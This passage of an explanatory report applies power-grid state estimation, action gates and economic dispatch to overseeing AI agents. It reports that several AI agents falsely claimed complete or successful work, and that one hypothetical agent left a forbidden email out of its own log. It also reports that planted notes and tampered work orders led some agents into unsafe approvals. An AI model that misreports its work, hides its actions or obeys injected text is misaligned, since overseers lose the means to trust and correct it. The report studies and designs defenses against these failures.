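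Xia's new gate adds evidence from customers' smart meters, which the attacker did not control. After the ordinary gate approves a request, the new gate reads up to four meters where the model predicts the largest voltage increase. It adds the predicted increase to each measured voltage and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. For example, if false data put the present voltage at 3.6 percent above nominal and the action would add 1 percentage point, the ordinary gate would approve the request at 4.6 percent. If a meter showed 4.3 percent, the total would be 5.3 percent and the new gate would reject the request. As a final test, the new gate carries out a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the measured effect with the prediction.

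Under the attack, this gate approved 3.1 percent of unsafe requests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 7.3 percent. It also wrongly rejected 22 percent of safe requests. In a version without the final test, most of the wrongly rejected requests would have ended within half a percent of the limit. Few ordinary requests would come that close, so the false-rejection rate would probably be much lower for them.

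How the gate used the meters mattered as much as having them. Xia also fed the four readings into the state estimator, which treated them as four more measurements among many. With both methods set to reject about 10 percent of safe requests, the estimator let through 32 percent of unsafe ones, compared with 8 percent when the readings could veto a request directly. The false solar data outweighed the new evidence, and the estimate moved only about a sixth of the way back toward the truth. FirstEnergy's operators handled the telephone calls in much the same way, weighing each one against a picture of the grid that was already wrong.

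Xia then let the attacker tailor the false data to the new gate. The gate's first version approved 87 percent of unsafe requests under this attack, because it still relied partly on the solar installations' own reports to predict the voltage increase. Basing the prediction on the operator's instructions to the installations removed that weakness. A tailored attack on the corrected gate still succeeded for 20 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 78 percent for the estimator with the extra meters. Independent measurements are therefore not enough if the rest of the calculation depends on the suspect source.

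### Wrong records

A grid's records can be wrong even without an attack. Local lines carry power on three sets of wires called phases, and a utility's database may list a solar installation on the wrong phase. Xia tested this error and five others. The table gives the share of unsafe requests each gate approved, and the last row gives the false-rejection rate.

| Problem | Ordinary gate | Gate with independent evidence |
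|---|---|---|
| False data from all solar installations | 95% | 3% |
| False data from the requesting group only | 39% | 3% |
| Solar installation recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong electrical properties recorded for a line | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage control switched off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong transformer setting recorded | 14% | 1% |
| Wrong status recorded for a capacitor or switch | 0% | 0% |
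| Safe requests rejected when all data are correct | 3% | 22% |

The new gate was least effective against phase errors and wrong line properties. Smart meters are independent of the solar installations' data, but the utility determines which phase each meter is on from the same database the model uses, so an error there corrupts both the model and the interpretation of the meter readings that should correct it. The partial test of the action helped because it compares the model's prediction with the grid's actual response, but small discrepancies were hard to distinguish from ordinary meter noise.

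The last kind of record error was large enough for the bad-data tests to catch, so neither gate approved an unsafe request. But the ordinary gate rejected every safe request when a switch's recorded status was wrong, and 57 percent of them when a capacitor's recorded status was wrong. Rejecting safe requests is better than approving unsafe ones, but the gate would remain nearly useless until somebody corrected the record.

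### Voluntary and mandatory checking

The results so far do not depend on who makes the requests. Xia also let three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. The models had tools to run the estimator, predict an action's effect and read the smart meters. Xia expected that without a gate, the false data would mislead them as it had misled the ordinary gate.

The agents read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes without being told to, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. They caused no violations in 174 decisions on unsafe requests under false data, while a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every such request. However, the agents' caution meant that they released only 68 to 76 percent of the solar power that was safe to release, compared with 96 percent for the script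 combined with the independent gate.

The agents' checking was easy to disrupt. When Xia added a note to the request data stating that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Opus was unaffected. When Xia applied the independent gate to the agents' decisions in all conditions, it removed seven violations and added none.

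A further trial separated the quality of a check from the decision to use it. Haiku and Sonnet could now call the independent gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent submitted, while in the mandatory version it carried out only what the gate had approved. Each model ran 298 episodes in each version, some with false data and the misleading note, some with phase errors, and some with correct data.

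Requiring the gate did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Haiku already used the gate in 93 percent of voluntary episodes and Sonnet in all of them, so the requirement could add few checks. Almost all the violations came from actions the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors, which consulting the gate more often cannot correct.

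This is a poor reason to leave the check optional, because a mandatory check protects against careless or manipulated agents, and a company cannot be sure in advance that it has none. Requiring the check eliminated all 72 violations by a script that never called the gate, but it also blocked every safe release, since the script had no approval for any of them. The trials used one family of models, one simulated grid and tools that Xia designed, and the attacker did not adapt to the agents' checks.

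### Independent evidence about software agents

A company has no equivalent of a voltmeter for its AI agents, and the easiest source of information about their work is their own reports, which are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

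The same problem occurs in real work, at a rate that depends on the tasks and on how researchers count. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, overstated success was the most common kind. One agent reported that it had repaired a database when its code was discarding every instruction meant to create the missing tables. A checker that took such a report as the present state would base its next calculation on a repair that had never worked.

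Having a second language model review the report isn't necessarily an independent check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service, where a database showed whether an agent had changed a booking or issued a refund. Five language models read transcripts and judged whether the task was complete. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, largely because confident closing statements misled them. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better.

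Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector built on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim with the agent's recorded actions. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The human annotators worked from the same records, so the result shows that a model can compare a report with a record, but not whether the record was complete.

Advani also found that outside verification may affect how often agents make false claims. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in 45 and 47 percent of cases, respectively. In telephone-service tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 percent. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the difference.

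### Records the agent does not write

Better evidence comes from the systems that agents act on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists database fields, changes in a code repository, test results, checksums and transaction receipts as evidence that does not depend on a model's account of events. For the fleet described earlier, the checker could read the database's load from the database server, committed spending from the payment system, and open network links from the network equipment. It would check the agents' statements against those records.

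Who writes a record matters more than how well it is protected. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that sends emails for a firm. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so later tampering should show. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The log still passes its integrity check because a signature cannot reveal that an entry was never written.

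Zhao gives a short proof of this using two hypothetical months with identical agent logs. In the first, the agent followed every rule. In the second, it also sent one forbidden email and left it out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both months, so it can never safely confirm that the agent followed the rules. One well-documented violation is enough to refute a claim of compliance, but confirming the claim requires a record that would have captured every violation. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

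Record-keeping laws may not be enough. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, starting with the first group of uses on December 2, 2027. As Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one design for an outside record. Software placed between an agent and its tools records every request, response and command in files that the agent can read but cannot change. After each session, a separate program compares these files with the agent's own account and computes a score from 0 to 1. Unmatched entries suggest hidden or invented actions, much as a large residual in the grid's bad-data tests suggests a faulty meter. The comparison checks what the agent did but not the reasons it gave.

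State estimation does more than compare two accounts, because physical laws tie every flow on the grid to the others. Companies have a few relationships of this kind. The requests an application sends should equal those its database receives, apart from known losses, and the payments in the purchasing system should equal those at the bank. A checker could calculate residuals from such pairs and, with enough of them, might identify the faulty source. This method is an inference from the grid, and it applies only to things companies can count. It can't test whether an agent's document is accurate or whether the agent treated a customer fairly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends combining automatic checks with specialized tests and human judgment for such goals.

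The wrong-phase problem also has a likely counterpart in agent oversight. In Zhao's example, people and the agent share one email account, so the gateway's log proves that somebody sent the fourth message, but not that the agent did. Two logs can also agree but both be wrong if they take user names, or the map of which service uses which network link, from the same outdated directory. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that a system should never label something simply "verified". The label should include who checked it, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent, and which assumptions they shared with it. For a fleet of agents, it should probably also include the time of the last good reading, since MISO's operators had the wrong model of the grid throughout the afternoon.

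## Testing a proposed action in a model before it is released

Once a checker has a reliable estimate of a system's current state, it can test a proposed action by calculating the state that would follow. Grid software routinely does this with a model of the network, and researchers have begun to place similar checks between AI agents and the systems they control. These checks can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for what the model covers. For much of the work that companies give to AI agents, nobody has a model good enough to support such a guarantee.

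### What a gate needs

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for language-model agents that propose changes to a power grid. The gate starts with a closed list of action types. An agent may ask to change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the load at a bus, or do nothing, and the request must name existing equipment and permitted amounts. The gate rejects anything else because it can only predict the effects of actions that its model can represent.

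The gate then applies the request to a copy of the estimated present state and calculates the resulting flows. Rafy used a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which ignores losses and voltage differences. The flows in the three-bus triangle were calculated the same way. The gate then checks the predicted result against written limits. The network must stay connected, every line must be within its rating, and every generator must be within its range. Cuts in load must stay within a total limit and a separate limit for critical customers.

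Finally, the agent must not be able to bypass the test. It has no credentials for the grid's equipment, so it can act only by submitting a request.

In symbols, let x be the present state, a the requested action, f̂(x, a) the state that the model predicts, and S the set of states that respect every limit. The gate releases the action only if

a is on the list and f̂(x, a) ∈ S.

If an action would break any limits in the model, the gate leaves the grid alone, lists those limits, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It does not consider the reason for the request. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The gate only has to predict the overload, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious wording might miss the tampering.

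Rafy proves that no released action takes the grid outside S if three assumptions hold: every command to the equipment passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model exactly predicts the quantities that the limits apply to. The gate releases an action only if the predicted next state is in S. Because the prediction is exact, the real next state is also in S, and no other command can reach the equipment.

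For a company's software agents, the first assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. A coding agent that can run any script has an effectively unlimited list of actions, and a script may contain a password that opens another route to the same database. The second assumption fails if the equipment or software does something other than what the gate approved. The third fails if a meter, a map of the network or a recorded rating is wrong, as in Xia's experiments with false solar data. It can also fail if the state changes before somebody carries out the action.

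Even if all three hold, the guarantee covers only the limits on the list. TwinGridShield does not test contingencies, so it would approve the 70-megawatt plan for the triangle even though that plan fails the N-1 test.

The release rule tests one action at a time, so it can release actions that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose a database server is running at 50 percent of capacity, and two agents each propose work that would add 30 percentage points. If the gate tests both against the same snapshot, it predicts 80 percent each time and releases both, and the total demand is then 110 percent of capacity. To prevent this, the gate would have to include every released action in the state, even those that have not started, before testing the next one. The agent that asks first would still get the capacity, whether or not its work is the most valuable, because finding the best combination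 of actions is a separate optimization problem.

The other consequence arises when the system is already outside S. If a line is carrying 110 percent of its rating, the rule blocks an action that would bring it down to 102 percent, because the next state would still be outside S, even though doing nothing would be worse. Blocking an action can therefore be riskier than allowing it, and a practical gate would need a different rule for emergencies or a person who can respond quickly.

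### TwinGridShield's results

Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-bus grid with five generators and 20 lines. A program that made random choices, not a language model, produced the proposals. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, the program imitated an agent under attack and chose an unsafe action with a probability of 84 percent, which produced 421 unsafe proposals. The gate released none of them, and it blocked no safe proposals. A format check let through all 421 because they were correctly formatted, and a text filter that looked for four signs of an attack let through 210.

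As Rafy acknowledges, the perfect score confirms only that the program follows its own rule. Rafy used the same grid model to label the proposals as safe or unsafe and to run the gate, so the labels and the gate's decisions could differ only if the software had a bug. The 84 percent figure was a setting in the experiment, not a measurement of how often attackers can mislead a real language model.

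In a second, more informative set of trials, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged but altered the simulated grid, so the two no longer matched. The table gives the resulting unsafe-approval rates.

| Size of the mismatch | Each load is wrong by a random amount up to this size | Every true line rating is this far below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
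| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in the loads partly cancel out, because one bus draws more power than the model predicts while another draws less. The rating errors all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If the model rates a line at 100 megawatts and its true rating is 80, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 megawatts on it. The unknown relay setting behind the 1965 blackout was an error of this kind.

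The gate blocked no safe actions in these trials either. It cannot block a safe action when the model overstates the ratings, because any flow above the model's rating is also above the true one.

A safety margin can protect against some of this. Suppose a line's true rating is F, and the model's prediction of its flow is never wrong by more than ε megawatts. If the gate requires the predicted flow to be at most F − ε, the real flow is at most (F − ε) + ε = F. For the triangle's rating of 80 megawatts and an error of up to 10, the gate would have to block any action with a predicted flow above 70. This guarantee requires only a known bound on the error. But when the prediction is exactly right, the gate needlessly blocks every action that would have put between 70 and 80 megawatts on the line. Rafy treats the size of the margin as a decision for the people who run the grid.

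The measured rates would probably change with a different source of proposals. An unsafe action gets through only if it exceeds the limit by less than the model's error. An agent that tries to use every available megawatt would propose more such actions than one that makes large mistakes. The trials also covered only single actions, with artificial line ratings and no voltage limits.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

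TwinGridShield tests one action from one starting point. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program aimed to prove in advance that an AI system would stay within its limits from every plausible starting point. Its first director, David Dalrymple, described the plan in the founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a related position paper, named the wider family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI".

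The gatekeeper in the thesis has three main ingredients. The world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world that matters for the task. AI models would help human experts write it in a language that people can read and audit. The specification defines what counts as safe. For example, it might set an upper bound on the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had the system done nothing. The proof certificate is a written argument that the system meets the specification in the world model.

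An AI model would search for the proof, and a small, separately verified program would check it. This division of labor is central to the plan because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku without trusting the person who filled it in. After deployment, a monitor would compare incoming data with the world model. If the verification failed, a more conservative backup system with stronger guarantees would take over.

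Dalrymple named electricity balancing as one possible demonstration, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. The thesis lists criteria for choosing a field, including that it be "known in principle", meaning that scientists already understand how it works and can measure it, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small errors in the starting data do not swamp the forecast. A grid largely meets these criteria. Grids also range from trivial examples to national networks, and engineers already have methods to compare with the new ones.

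In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), Dalrymple added an economic reason. British grid operators spend more than £3 billion a year on balancing, partly because they do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout and so keep large reserves. Dalrymple argued that engineers could turn requirements such as a minimum voltage, or a certain number of minutes of backup power, into equations for an AI system to satisfy. He stated that the guarantee lasts only as long as the real grid is consistent with the model, which is also Rafy's third assumption.

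The program moved away from this plan in November 2025, when it stopped funding specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The program's tools would also cover a wider range of uses, including "auditable multi-agent systems".

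Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for machine learning to software tools for writing and checking proofs. The original thesis expressed hope for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann thinks this is now less likely to come in time, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy dispatch remains on a long list of possible later applications.

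ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, some of which concern the containment of AI agents. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to a failed trial, so it is little evidence of whether a gatekeeper could work on a grid, but it makes an early demonstration on one less likely.

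### The argument over world models

Critics of the original plan mostly accept that AI systems will be able to find proofs, but they doubt that anyone can write a trustworthy world model for the risks that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them assurance about bugs in the code, but no assurance that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer running the code would not short-circuit.

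Dickson also argues that to prove a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeler would have to know where the answer might end up and how each reader would react to it. Dickson adds that even if someone wrote such a model, nobody could collect the data to start it from. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

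Ammann's main answer, given in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* before becoming director, is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Researchers call this a sound overapproximation because the model covers everything that could happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't. The safety margin for the triangle's line works the same way. If the model is wrong, the runtime monitor provides a second defense.

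Ammann also describes a way to reduce what the gate has to prove. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, conservative one stands by. The gate only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the system will remain in a state from which the simpler controller can recover, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If the gate cannot show that recovery will remain possible, the simpler controller takes over at the next step.

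The specification can itself contain a probability, so the proof may show that harm is sufficiently unlikely rather than impossible. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the program, made this point in reply to Dickson's complaint that its supporters promise a failure rate of zero.

These replies are convincing for grids but much less so for open-ended work, as Ammann partly concedes. Ammann thinks the approach fits electrical grids and supply chains well but chatbots poorly, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is also less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds responded in the comments that supporters cite "well-understood closed domains" when defending the method's feasibility, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing for its importance. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that anyone could produce overapproximations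 tight enough to be useful, and asked for a working demonstration.

A model that allows for every conceivable effect of a software release would be sound, but a gate that used it would block every release. On the grid, physical laws rule out most conceivable effects of an action, so a margin of a few megawatts can be enough.

The arguments for and against testing actions in a model apply to different actions in a fleet of AI agents. The network agent's changes are promising candidates for prediction because routers and firewalls forward traffic according to written rules that a program can simulate. Spending and server load are also fairly predictable, but a customer's reaction to the wording of an email is not. A company could use a predictive gate to approve or block the predictable actions and use other checks for the rest, although no published trial seems to have tested this division.

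### Gates for software agents

The gates that researchers have built for office, web and phone agents mostly match actions against rules. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, start from policies written in ordinary language. Before the agents begin work, a language model translates the policies into facts that can be true or false and rules that combine them. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

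not (the information is sensitive and the action publishes it).

When an agent overseen by QuadSentinel tries to post a secret access key to a public site, a language model classifies the key as secret and the site as public. A logical check finds that the post would break a rule, and a "referee", also a language model, blocks it and explains why, so that the agent can try again without the key. QuadSentinel also checks the messages between agents, so it can stop a malicious instruction before it reaches the next agent. It keeps a risk score for each agent and applies stricter checks to those with high scores.

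On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2 percent of the unsafe cases and 2.3 percent of the safe ones. The checks increased running time by about a third.

These numbers depend heavily on design choices. QuadSentinel normally has a small model make the first ruling and a stronger model review each denial. With a single referee and no review, it caught every unsafe case but also blocked 34.1 percent of the safe ones. The review removed most of these false alarms but apparently also cleared about one unsafe case in seven. These results come from GPT-4o and its smaller version, which are now old models.

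QuadSentinel's logic is exact, but it relies on a language model's judgments, which can be wrong. If the model wrongly decides that a piece of information isn't sensitive, the rule will let it through. An attacker might try to cause that error. The system also cannot enforce a policy that nobody wrote, and the same is true of the grid gate's limits.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what several agents do in sequence. In its main example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, and the sales agent may not know where the figures came from.

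OpenAgentFlow sends every action through one shared gate just before the action takes effect, whether the agent is tapping a phone screen or calling another program. The gate records sensitive values when they first appear, such as a phone number returned by an address book. If the same number later appears in an email, the gate can recognize it, even if a different agent wrote the email. The gate relies on its own records and does not treat an agent's statement about where the data came from as evidence.

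An action passes through up to four stages. The gate first applies explicit rules about who may do what, then looks for sensitive content and traces its source. If the case is still unclear, a semantic check assesses the action's meaning. A final reviewer, which can be a large language model, decides the remaining cases.

In a 300-case test that Chen and colleagues designed, OpenAgentFlow's gate blocked 95.35 percent of the 172 actions it should have blocked and 7.81 percent of the 128 it should have allowed. Most of the errors involved disguised sensitive values or harmless numbers that resembled sensitive ones. AgentSpec, an existing rule checker, was 93 percent accurate when it received the history of earlier actions, compared with 94 percent for OpenAgentFlow. This suggests that access to the shared history may matter more than the rest of the design.

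In a larger test of 1,220 cases from a public collection, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 1.96 percent of the safe ones. When the language model that served as final reviewer judged every case directly, it caught 98.58 percent of the unsafe actions but stopped 11.41 percent of the safe ones, so the rules mainly prevented false alarms in this test. Results were worse on a simulated Android phone, where the gate blocked 82.5 percent of attacks in 98 usable runs.

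The table compares the three gates. The tests differ too much for the error rates to rank them.

| Gate | What it checks | Does it predict the next state? | Unsafe-approval rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGridShield | Line flows, generator limits, connections and load cuts after the action | Yes, with a grid model | 0% if the model is exact; up to 30.09% in the mismatch tests | 0% |
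| QuadSentinel | Messages and actions against rules translated from written policies | No | 14.8% on AgentHarm | 2.3% |
| OpenAgentFlow | Permissions, content and the source of data across agents | No | 4.65% and 3.41% in the two larger tests; 17.5% on Android | 7.81% and 1.96%; 3.45% on Android |

A rule can replace a prediction when the type of action already shows the harm. For example, no simulation is needed to know that posting a secret key makes it public. Rules are less useful when the harm depends on quantities. When the coding, scheduling and network agents' plans converge on one database link, no agent exceeds its permissions or sends data to the wrong place. QuadSentinel and OpenAgentFlow would not flag the plans unless somebody had foreseen that combination and written a rule against it. A model of the database and its links could detect the danger by adding up the traffic, but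 it would miss the payroll data in the customer's report. A checker for the whole fleet would therefore probably need both rules and a model, with one shared record of what the agents have already done.

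## Combining many proposals into one plan within shared limits

A gate that tests proposals one at a time gives scarce capacity to whoever asks first. Economic dispatch avoids this by choosing every power plant's output in a single calculation. The calculation also produces a price for each limit, so participants can see how much their use of a line costs everyone else. A central checker could combine AI agents' proposals the same way if the agents' demands can be added together, their costs are comparable and their offers are truthful.

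### The dispatch formula

Economic dispatch with line limits chooses the outputs p₁, p₂, … that

minimize Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ

subject to

- Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢ
- −Fₖ ≤ Σᵢ Hₖᵢ(pᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₖ for every line k
- pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ for every plant i

Here pᵢ is the output in megawatts of the plant at bus i, cᵢ is the price in its offer, and dᵢ is the load at that bus. Fₖ is the rating of line k. Hₖᵢ is a power transfer distribution factor, the share of each megawatt entering the grid at bus i that travels over line k on its way to a chosen reference bus.

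The objective is the total cost per hour. The first condition makes generation equal load. The second keeps every line within its rating in both directions, and the third keeps every plant within its output range. According to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)*, European markets use the same formula to trade power between countries, usually treating each country as a single bus.

Flows in this formula are a linear function of output, so the total flow on a line is the sum of the flows each plant causes. This linearity comes from the DC approximation, which becomes less accurate as lines carry more power. Operators therefore have to check the result against the full equations and redispatch if it breaks a limit.

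### Two requests that are unsafe together

Suppose each line in the three-bus triangle has a normal rating of 100 megawatts, and the load at the city, C, is 240 megawatts. Plant A offers up to 120 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B offers up to 120 at $30. A third plant, in the city, offers up to 240 at $60.

As before, line A–C carries two thirds of plant A's output and one third of plant B's, and line B–C carries the reverse. If a and b are the two plants' outputs, the limits that matter are

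- Line A–C: (2/3)a + (1/3)b ≤ 100
- Line B–C: (1/3)a + (2/3)b ≤ 100

Plant A's request for 120 megawatts would put 80 on line A–C and 40 on line B–C, and plant B's request would do the reverse. Each request is safe alone, but together they would put 120 megawatts on each line.

The city's plant supplies the remaining 240 − a − b megawatts, so the total cost per hour is 14,400 − 40a − 30b dollars. The cheapest safe plan fills both lines, with 100 megawatts from plant A, 100 from plant B and 40 from the city's plant. The table compares this plan with the plans that a first-come, first-served gate would produce.

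| Plan | A (MW) | B (MW) | C (MW) | Line A–C (MW) | Line B–C (MW) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests in full (unsafe) | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | $6,000 |
| Plant A asks first | 120 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 | $7,800 |
| Plant B asks first | 60 | 120 | 60 | 80 | 100 | $8,400 |
| Economic dispatch | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | $7,400 |

All three lower plans stay within the limits while every line is working, but this doesn't show whether they would if a line failed. Serving the first request in full costs $400 or $1,000 an hour more than economic dispatch, depending on which plant's request comes first.

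### What one more megawatt is worth

When both lines are full, the two limits become equations, and solving them gives a = 2F₁ − F₂ and b = 2F₂ − F₁, where F₁ is the rating of line A–C and F₂ is the rating of line B–C.

If line A–C could carry 101 megawatts, plant A would produce 102, plant B 99 and the city's plant 39, and the cost would fall by $50 an hour, to $7,350. If line B–C could carry 101 instead, the outputs would be 99, 102 and 39, and the cost would fall by $20, to $7,380. These savings per extra megawatt, which economists call shadow prices, hold only for small changes in the ratings. At a rating of 110 on line A–C, plant A reaches its maximum, and raising that rating further saves nothing.

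The shadow prices also prove that no safe plan is cheaper. Multiply the limit on line A–C by 50 and the limit on line B–C by 20, then add them:

40a + 30b ≤ 7,000

The left side is what plants A and B save compared with running only the city's plant, so the cost can't be less than $14,400 − $7,000 = $7,400. Someone who distrusts the software can check its answer this way without repeating the search, much as the small program in ARIA's plan would check a proof that an AI model had found.

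Shadow prices on lines lead to a different electricity price at each bus. Kekatos, in *Network-constrained Economic Dispatch*, gives the general formula. In the notation used here, it is

πᵢ = λ − Σₖ Hₖᵢμₖ

where πᵢ is the price at bus i, λ is the price at the reference bus, and μₖ is the shadow price of line k (negative if the line is full in the reverse direction). Engineers call πᵢ a locational marginal price. It equals the cost of supplying one more megawatt at that bus.

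The price in the city is $60, because the city's own plant would supply the next megawatt. A megawatt sent from A uses two thirds of a megawatt of capacity on line A–C and one third on line B–C. That capacity is worth $33.33 + $6.67 = $40 an hour to everyone else, so the price at A is $60 − $40 = $20. The same calculation gives $30 at B. A proposed new plant at A with a cost of $25 would raise the total cost if it ran, because its cost is above the price at A, even though it is below the city's $60. The owner can see this from the price at A, without any information about plant B or the lines.

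At these prices, the city's customers pay $14,400 an hour and the plants receive $7,400. The other $7,000 is the value of the two full lines ($50 × 100 plus $20 × 100). Kekatos notes that operators distribute this surplus by auctioning financial rights to it.

The operator still has to send quantities along with prices. At $20, plant A exactly covers its cost at any output, so the price alone doesn't limit it to 100 megawatts.

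### How operators run the calculation

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, solves this problem every five minutes. ERCOT's *Real-Time 101* (2026), a set of training slides, lists the inputs as the offers, a model of the network, and current conditions such as demand, plant outputs and line flows. An offer is a curve of up to ten price-quantity pairs, and the price cannot fall as the quantity rises. The software returns an output level for each plant and a price for each location.

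One exercise in the slides has three plants serving 1,100 megawatts of load. With no line limit, they produce 200, 350 and 550 megawatts, and the price is $40 everywhere. When a line can carry only 100 megawatts from the cheapest plant, the outputs become 100, 300 and 700 megawatts, and the prices at the plants become $15, $35 and $50.

PJM, the largest US operator, works on a much bigger scale. It serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Topological Constraints* (2026) puts its network at about 20,000 buses. According to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor, load peaked at 156,256 megawatts in 2025. Congestion, which occurs when lines are full, cost $3.2 billion that year, up from $1.8 billion in 2024.

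Grid operators differ in how far ahead they plan. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026) contrasts MISO, which optimizes one interval at a time, with California's operator, which optimizes several intervals together, carries out the plan for the first, and then optimizes again. Planning ahead matters because plants need time to change their output.

Operators must also keep some capacity in reserve. ERCOT (2025) announced on December 5, 2025, that it had begun choosing energy and reserves together in real time, instead of fixing the reserves a day ahead. According to a presentation published by ESIG (2026), an association of energy engineers, the software now calculates every five minutes whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve.

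Dispatch software applies line limits less strictly than the formula suggests. *Optimization Learning* (2025) notes that US operators model them as soft limits, which the solution may exceed at a high penalty. This lets the software return an answer even when no plan satisfies every limit. Monitoring Analytics attributes 11 percent of PJM's average real-time price in 2025 to these penalties. A soft limit would be reasonable for an agent's use of a server, which can run slowly for a few minutes. It would be a bad way to forbid publishing customer records, because a valuable enough job could outweigh the penalty.

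### Demands that add up and costs that compare

Much of what agents share adds up across their actions, including spending, storage, network traffic and computing time. The counterpart of H would be a table showing how much of each resource one unit of each action uses, which a company could estimate from past measurements. Waiting time doesn't add up this way, because a few more requests can slow a nearly full server dramatically. The company would have to limit the server's load instead, to a level at which delays are still tolerable. Grid engineers similarly use a rating in megawatts to control a wire's temperature.

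Some entries in the table would be negative. For example, a job that deletes old files frees storage for other jobs. Similarly, plants A and B push power along line A–B in opposite directions, and their flows cancel at 100 megawatts each. Reviewing proposals separately can therefore block safe combinations as well as approve unsafe ones.

If agents can shrink their jobs, a single price on computation can divide a computing budget among them. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to decide how much computation a language model should spend on each of many questions. At any given price, the software calculates the best amount for each question, and that amount falls as the price rises. To find the right price, the software tries the middle of a range, then keeps the upper half if the total computation exceeds the budget and the lower half if it doesn't. It repeats this until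 the total matches the budget. The same search could divide computing time among agents if the checker knew how much each gained from an extra hour.

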